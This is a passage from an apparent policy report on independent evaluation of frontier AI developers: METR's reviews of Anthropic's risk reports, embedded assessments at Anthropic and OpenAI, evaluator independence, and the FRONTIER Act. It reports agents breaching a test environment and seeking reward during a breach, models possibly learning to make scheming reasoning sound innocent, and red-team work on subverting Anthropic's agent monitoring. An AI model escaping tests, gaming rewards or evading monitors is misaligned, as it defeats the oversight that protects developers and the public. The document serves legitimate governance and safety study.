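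A compliance audit would probably have missed the weak evidence too. An auditor would have checked whether Anthropic published its report when its policy required, covered the right models and followed its own review procedure, and Anthropic could have passed all three checks with the same evidence.

The public version also left out some examples that METR saw, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public that the missing material was worrying, but readers still cannot judge how worrying it was.

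METR had raised objections of this sort before. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research and development. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This exchange resembles the one the FRONTIER Act would require, though Anthropic took part voluntarily and there was no deadline.

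An IVO reviewing the October findings would have had a right to see records and interview staff, and the company could not have vetoed its report. But the IVO would also have had to decide whether a model meets the standard when it is probably safe but the evidence is too weak to be sure. The bill requires mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk, which seems to require more than a best guess. An IVO's report must identify any "material weakness", and the IVO could reasonably list the poor evidence as one. A more lenient IVO could accept the best guess and approve the company's practices.

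Anthropic gave METR comments before the October review came out, which led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. Anthropic has made no known public reply to the review. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic explained in general terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. In response to this problem, Anthropic lets evaluators see more and publish their conclusions, and it announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work on the review under the older terms.

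In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the most detailed defence of the company's secrecy, in a statement about a separate study of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

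That is a reasonable ground for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government official who can keep secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the full assessment on request. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on it.

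METR used the same access to review another part of the August document, on the danger of AI automating its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

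METR needed unreleased benchmark scores and interviews with researchers for its wider assessment, and it could still conclude only that the model had plausibly crossed the company's own threshold. A compliance auditor with a checklist and a few weeks would probably have had to accept the company's interpretation.

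## Evaluators who work inside the company

METR's reviewers judged Anthropic's August risk report by reading it. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators instead get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much like that of an employee doing similar work, usually at a desk in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this could work and argues that frontier developers should start now. Most of the team works at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

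### What an outside test cannot see

Suppose an outside group tests a new model by sending prompts through an external interface and reading the answers. The group may learn that the model sometimes tries to break out of a test environment. Meanwhile, the developer's staff are running thousands of copies of that model on company work. The group cannot tell which copies can access the model weights, which are monitored, or how long it takes for a person to read a warning.

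OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of internal use. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors reading models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face breach began. The figure could be accurate and still mislead outsiders about how much was monitored. Someone who could see the whole system would have been more likely to ask about the other categories. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

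A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test remotely, but the testers would have to trust that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly.

Embedded evaluators can also examine a model while it is being trained. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. Tests of a finished model cannot show when a trait like this appeared. They also cannot show whether signs of scheming vanished because the model improved or because it learned to make its reasoning sound innocent.

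### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein of METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. He spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. Rein wrote a 26-page report for the company, and METR published more detailed findings in May.

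Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, which fixed one of them within a day. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any single attack was much lower.

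Rein was confident partly because the models knew little about Anthropic's controls. In one test, models had to tell good plans for subverting those controls from bad ones. The best model scored 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90% on a smaller sample. Rein expected that misaligned models with full knowledge of the monitoring system could get away with critical attacks, so the test result is less reassuring for later models. Anthropic's agents do a growing share of the company's technical work and could learn how its systems fit together.

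The pilot involved one person and one part of the company's defences. METR's published account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, and Anthropic had no formal duty to act on what Rein found.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, went to OpenAI in July and August to find out how the agents in the Hugging Face breach had behaved and why. Their investigation, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered the period from 26 June to 13 July.

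OpenAI and the investigators planned two days on site, but the work took six. The evidence included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used to coordinate, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Three people could not read all the evidence, so they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

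The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had seen a growing tendency to seek reward in o3, a model released in 2025, so later training seems not to have removed it completely. A test of the finished model might also have revealed this motive, but being on site gave the investigators the record of an actual incident and the chance to ask staff how they had compiled it.

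The terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the visit. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI therefore used this power sparingly in August, but the terms would have let it remove far more.

### Seven decisions

Both pilots were partly improvised. Charnock and colleagues identify seven things that a developer and its evaluators should settle beforehand. The table compares a strong and a weak version of each.

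| Decision | Strong version | Weak version | What the weak version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agent monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment, at a minimum | A single system | Faults between systems, such as an alarm that works but reaches nobody |
| Information | Systems, staff and documents; the developer must give a reason for refusing a request | Documents alone | A check on whether daily practice matches the documents |
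| Duration | Continuous presence | A fixed period | Changes after the evaluators leave, and questions still open on the last day |
| Timing, if not continuous | Regular reviews, plus one after each serious incident or major change | Whenever the developer agrees | Scrutiny at times when the developer expects bad news |
| Terms | Access, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | The developer controls access and the evaluators' notes as the work proceeds | Freedom to follow up an awkward finding |
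| Disclosure | A detailed public report at least every quarter | A statement that a review took place | Any basis for judging the result |
| Escalation | A senior safety officer, then the board, then government in exceptional cases | No agreed route | A way past a manager who ignores a warning |

Suppose evaluators discover in March that no monitor covers a group of agents that can start training runs. Under the strong versions, they tell the safety officer at once and go to the board if nothing changes. The quarterly report then describes the gap, without details that would help an attacker. The developer publishes what it will do about it, and the evaluators, who still work there, check the repair.

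Under the weak versions, the evaluators report to the team that runs the monitors, and the public learns only that a review took place from 1 to 31 March. A customer might reasonably take that as good news. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would have the same result, because it would let a developer block the findings after seeing them. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to block the findings that outsiders most need.

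Unannounced visits are the hardest kind of review to arrange. They let evaluators see a company on an ordinary day, but visitors need vetting, equipment and supervision before they can see anything sensitive. Evaluators who are always present avoid this problem. Reviews after an incident often depend on the developer telling the evaluators that it happened.

Charnock and colleagues also doubt that companies will agree to let evaluators report to a government while the arrangement remains voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would settle that by law, at least for imminent dangers.

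### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. A large bank understands its risks better than any outsider, so regulators put people inside it. Anthropic compares the evaluators working inside it to bank examiners, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

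Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or send them home. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

International nuclear inspection is a closer match in some ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities under agreements with individual countries. A country must consent to each inspector, may send its own officials along, and limits routine inspection to agreed points. But states without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept such an agreement, whereas no law yet requires an AI company to host evaluators.

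Another difference is how few evaluators there are for the amount of work they review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that the six METR staff at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic's September figures covered more than 30,000 agents running at once, or about 5,000 for each evaluator. The evaluators can work from samples, as financial auditors do, and use AI to read transcripts if they check its work.

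METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Placing six people at each of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI would take 30 of them.

### What worries the developers

An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations or see screens unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets with company laptops, separate rooms, activity logs, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they may join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival.

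Working on site also keeps secrets off the networks of small organisations that attackers have already targeted. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. METR (2026) also describes six internal levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to small groups.

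Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to see things as its staff do, and Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the evaluators' findings. However, Clubic reported that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Unless Anthropic clears a few METR staff to act as reviewers, its secrecy rules will hinder this safeguard for METR's independence.

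**Legal exposure.** Evaluators' records can end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to produce its security consultant's report. Evaluators could promise to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Developers could correct factual errors before publication and publish a reply. In return, Charnock and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

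They accept that much of the legal and reputational risk will remain, because the purpose of an assessment is to find faults. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators, which is an argument for making the duty apply to every company.

Hosting evaluators takes staff time, because the company has to vet them, set up their equipment and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer would reduce this work. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face breach slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays", so an assessment that prevented one such incident could easily save more time than it took. The burden is probably heavier for evaluators, who have fewer people to spare from other testing.

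### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The evaluators' industry body has set out minimum conditions for embedded work in an open letter. Charnock and colleagues list these:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control of their reports.
- They disclose and manage conflicts of interest.
- They have no significant commercial ties to the developer they assess.
- They accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

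These four conditions mostly protect evaluators' judgement, and an evaluator could meet them all while seeing very little. METR's own proposal, published on 14 October, deals more with access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

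### The promises of September and the contracts since

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside review team with continuing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. One of its main purposes would be to verify that Anthropic followed its stated safety practices. Sam Altman similarly promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access.

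Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, Reuters reported in October, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. By early December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
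| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
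| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of models and records from that run; a second assessment under discussion |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

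The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out OpenAI's terms, which it agreed with all four evaluators on 16 November.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter because a new design can make a model's reasoning harder for monitors to read, an effect Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

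METR's right to dispute redactions in public is valuable, but Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's autumn study of the company's research suggest that "narrow" redaction categories can still cover a lot.

The other two Anthropic arrangements are weaker by the Forum's standards. SecureBio cannot publish its review without Anthropic's approval, so it lacks full editorial control. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work.

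OpenAI's contracts fall well short of Altman's pledge. thezvi notes that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from its promise. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and tied them to the White House accord, which has weaker terms. The agreements are useful as pilots, and Apollo is asking the right questions about internal models.

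Under one of its terms, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against errors and gossip, but it could also keep important information out of Apollo's reports. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered the team to ignore a warning, and no document records the order. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

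The most detailed public findings from embedded work still come from the visits before the September pledges. If Transluce started when OpenAI signed the contract, its six weeks end on 28 December, and Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027. In October, METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests.

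## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they assess

Apollo Research, which examines OpenAI's models from inside the company, generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). According to its website, METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Most people would probably consider METR more independent.

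But METR depends on the companies in other ways. They give it large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers to process, and it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could stop paying Apollo or stop giving METR access.

Money is only one way to influence an evaluator. Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator, who controls its access and who decides what it may publish. Its staff may be influenced by where they hope to work next, or may hold convictions that affect how they read the evidence. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

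### Choice, money and access

A developer can get a milder report without pressuring its evaluator, by choosing which assessment to commission. Suppose one group proposes to attack the company's monitoring for two months, while two cheaper groups propose a set of standard tests. If the developer hires one of the cheaper groups, the public gets a milder report than the first group would have produced, even if the evaluator works honestly and reports everything it finds. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's autumn contracts, since OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

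Apollo refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's result, the most direct financial conflict. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. An evaluator paid a flat fee still has an interest in winning the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

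Taking staff off an evaluation because of a conflict of interest can be difficult. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former employees may hold shares they cannot yet sell. If the only person in a small group who understands a developer's systems owns some of its stock, the group must either accept the conflict or do a worse evaluation.

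The best evidence on dependence through access comes from METR itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored them. No company had the right to veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR nevertheless listed several ways in which its need for good relations had shaped the work:

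- Any company could leave the pilot silently before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could redact private information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

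METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often good editing. The most troubling concession is that a company could leave without readers knowing. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a bad draft, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to suspect there had been another. METR took no fee from any of the companies, so money cannot explain these concessions.

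Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Such a law would protect evaluators' access better than a ban on fees.

An evaluator can also become too dependent on one company. METR's *Updates* page lists eight reviews, evaluations or security tests between January and early November 2026 that each covered a single developer's models or systems, and six of them concerned Anthropic. This is partly to Anthropic's credit, because it gave METR access more often. But if METR broke with Anthropic, it would lose the source of much of its published work on individual companies.

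### Publication and the next job

METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude had the weakest publication terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the labs, and that it did not want people to think it had audited either model. Evaluators now publish much more, though SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review.

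Even when an evaluator is free to publish its findings, readers may not be able to judge the evaluator itself. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information about its funding, its relationships with labs, and the labs' secrets into levels that run from public to tightly restricted. An evaluator needs some privacy while it negotiates access, but a reader who wants to know whether a company has recently threatened to withdraw that access may have to rely on what METR chooses to disclose.

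People often move between AI companies and their evaluators. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic and Josh Engels came from DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, was previously head of policy research at OpenAI (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). METR has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

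Hiring people from AI companies gives evaluators knowledge they could hardly get otherwise. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. Moves from evaluators to companies are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it, and rules about evaluators' funding would not address that.

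Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they assessed would help, though it would put off some recruits. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) also proposes making evaluation a career, with stable jobs and scholarships that require a period of service, so that fewer people treat it as a stop on the way to a frontier company.

### The charge of ideological bias

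Trump administration officials, by contrast, distrusted the groups best placed to review frontier models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out mathematically how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development for fear of human extinction, as Eastland reported, and these ties nearly made outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names David Sacks among METR's critics.

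METR does have ties to the movement. Its donors include Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which Xataka links closely to it. But METR is also funded by the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, which are harder to link to the movement.

Critics could argue that an evaluator that fears human extinction might exaggerate the danger of every model, or that it might go easy on Anthropic, whose leaders move in related circles. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom Xataka calls a founder of effective altruism. Xataka adds that this does not mean the Amodeis fund METR.

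METR's published record gives little support to the suspicion that it is set on raising the alarm, or to the suspicion that it is too friendly to Anthropic. In October it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. A few reports cannot rule out subtler bias, and an evaluator's convictions probably affect what it studies more than how it scores a test. METR was founded to look for catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to discover that a chatbot leaks medical records.

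Excluding evaluators with strong views on AI risk would exclude most of the field, and a person who is sure that AI is harmless is no more neutral than one who is sure it is dangerous. It would be more useful to have evaluators publish their methods and let people who disagree with them repeat the tests. This is difficult before a model's release, because those people need permission from the same company. A regulator that could order a second assessment from a group with different backers would solve that problem.

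### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who measured the factory's pollution and reported it to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

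1. The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Technicians measured some of the same pollution sources again, at random, to check the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Even auditing firms that worked under both systems at once made fewer false reports under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the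 reduction came from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that an auditor the client picks and pays may report what the client wants, and that a regulator can change this fairly quickly. It is weaker evidence about which change caused the effect, because the experimenters introduced the changes together. An AI law that copied only the central fund might get much less than the full effect.

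The largest difference between inspecting chimneys and assessing AI models is that a technician can measure a chimney again, but nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe that way. An AI regulator therefore could not pay assessors for getting the right answer, but it could check parts of their work. For example, a second team could check whether a company's monitors cover the share of activity the assessor reported, or rerun a dangerous-capability test to see whether it gives the same score.

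Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors. The most demanding tier of the FRONTIER Act would cover a handful of companies, which might have three or four licensed assessors among them. Random assignment would help less in such a small group, because every company would soon have worked with every assessor. But Gujarat's auditors sold cheap, routine reports, while today's AI evaluators care a good deal about the subject and publish under their own names. A developer-paid system may therefore work better at first than Gujarat's old system did. Gujarat may be a better guide to what would happen once assessment became an ordinary business.

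### Enron and the credit raters

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron while also selling it other services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other services. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen broke up the following year despite its reputation.

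Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The act also created a public board, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies, to inspect auditors. Audited companies still hire and pay their auditors.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty resembles what Congress banned for auditors after the Enron scandal, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, also helps Anthropic sell AI to businesses through their joint group. (Accenture began as the consulting arm of Andersen, Enron's auditor, but split off before the scandal and had no part in it.) Anthropic has said that in the long term, evaluators should be funded from pooled or government sources. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to compare evaluators to credit-rating agencies,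 which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

### What today's evaluators can afford

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reported. The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but the growth is clearly large.

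It still leaves METR tiny beside the companies. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and $71 million is about 0.7% of that. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, which can seek profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. NPR reported that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

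More money will not quickly produce more people who can test frontier models well. The shortage limits every remedy that depends on choosing between evaluators or replacing one that has grown too close to a client.

### The FRONTIER Act's rules on independence

The FRONTIER Act treats its two kinds of examiner differently. Section 4(c) forbids a developer to hire an auditor for the yearly compliance audit if either has a financial interest in the other, or to make any payment that depends on the result, according to the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website. The bill does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers shares, but a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a joint sales group like Accenture's.

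The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for independent verification organisations (IVOs) to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit their staff and leaders for independence from the industry. An applicant gets a licence only if it demonstrates that independence and the Under Secretary finds every part of its assessment plan adequate. Subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

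The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding, for example, that it misled officials about its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. Under one unusually tough ground, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to document any faults it finds.

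The threat of closure depends on someone discovering the failure, and officials might hesitate to close one of only three or four IVOs if that would leave a developer without an assessor. Section 5 also prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines apply only to developers.

**The developer still selects and retains its own IVO.** If an IVO delivers a harsh report in March, the developer could replace it with a gentler one before the next report is due in September, because Section 5 sets no minimum term for the engagement. The Under Secretary would see both reports and might object, but the other IVOs would already know what had happened to the strict one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have to report every year on how independent and how numerous the IVOs are, so Congress would at least hear if the market had started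 to reward leniency.

The bill contains something close to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary can demand extra assessments, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and section 5(h) seems to let the Under Secretary order them from a different IVO. Officials may never use this power. Requiring them to use it at random a few times a year would probably do more to keep evaluators honest than a longer list of conflict-of-interest rules.

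### Should assessors be immune from lawsuits?

Section 5(q) would protect a licensed IVO from any lawsuit over losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused through "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires intentional wrongdoing without justification and in disregard of an obvious danger, so even gross carelessness would not qualify.

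A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents until the court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Suppose an IVO approves a developer's monitoring without looking at it, and a model that should have set off an alarm then destroys records at several banks. The damage is $5 billion and nobody is hurt. The banks could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied in its report, because the exception to its immunity covers only death and injury. The IVO would not be immune if the damage were only $200 million, because the immunity covers only catastrophic risks, which start at $1 billion in damage.

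There is still a serious case for immunity. A billion dollars is about 14 times what METR raised in its record six months, so a single lawsuit could destroy almost any evaluator, even one that had done careful work. Insurers might refuse to cover evaluators because AI risks could affect many clients at once, a problem Koivula and Tlaie raise about insuring AI in general. Without protection, the small nonprofits with the most expertise would have good reason not to apply for a licence, and the work might go to large consulting firms that also sell services to developers. The developer is also a more sensible target for a lawsuit, because it built the model, decided to release it and has far more money.

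An independent verification organisation (IVO) that a developer picks and pays already has a commercial reason to be lenient, and fear of a lawsuit is one of its few reasons to be strict. Legal protection for anyone who follows official guidance also rewards assessors for working through a checklist, even though the guidance will always lag behind the models. Losing a licence would be a heavy penalty for a company whose only business is verification, but a much lighter one for a large firm with other business.

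The strength of this objection depends on who chooses the IVO. If the regulator assigned IVOs and had others check their work, immunity would do little harm, because a careless IVO would be caught long before a catastrophe. When the developer chooses, immunity removes one of the remaining reasons for the IVO to be strict. Congress could keep most of the protection while capping an IVO's liability at some multiple of its fees and withdrawing immunity altogether from any IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, which section 5 already forbids.

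### Who should choose and pay

The main remedies differ in who takes those two decisions away from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer | Developers look for the most lenient verifier |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | AI companies together, plus donors | Companies leave, or gain influence over the fund |
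| Levy with assignment by a regulator | The regulator | AI companies, through a compulsory fee | Too few evaluators; a poor match; political pressure on the regulator |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | Budget cuts, political pressure and difficulty hiring |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so no assessor's income would depend on the company it was examining. They also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as British listed companies must do with their auditors.

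Nguyen and colleagues' plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and on companies to keep paying. A company that disliked the results could leave, and the fund could not compel any company to open its systems. They try to prevent this with multi-year agreements that tie money to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access. They would also keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe" and spend it on shared testing tools.

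A compulsory levy would protect independence more reliably. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers a fee that covers the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend the fee to cover assessments. The regulator could then assign an IVO from the licensed list and let a developer reject one for a stated reason, such as the IVO's work for a direct competitor. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, though it would make the regulator's independence matter more.

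Government testers take no money from the companies, but they are not fully independent either. CAISI lost a director after four days, reportedly over ties to Anthropic, and it still needs developers' consent to test their models. A government that wants its own companies to beat China in AI might also prefer not to hear bad news about them. Government staff are probably most useful for classified tests and for checking a sample of private assessors' findings.

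Competition between licensed verifiers could attract people and money to a field short of both. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed the IVO model and helped draft the bill's language, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would stop the worst of that, but verifiers would still have to please the labs to be hired again. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary choose the IVO, while keeping the licences, the competition and most of the bill unchanged.

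## Boards, responsible officers and employees who raise concerns

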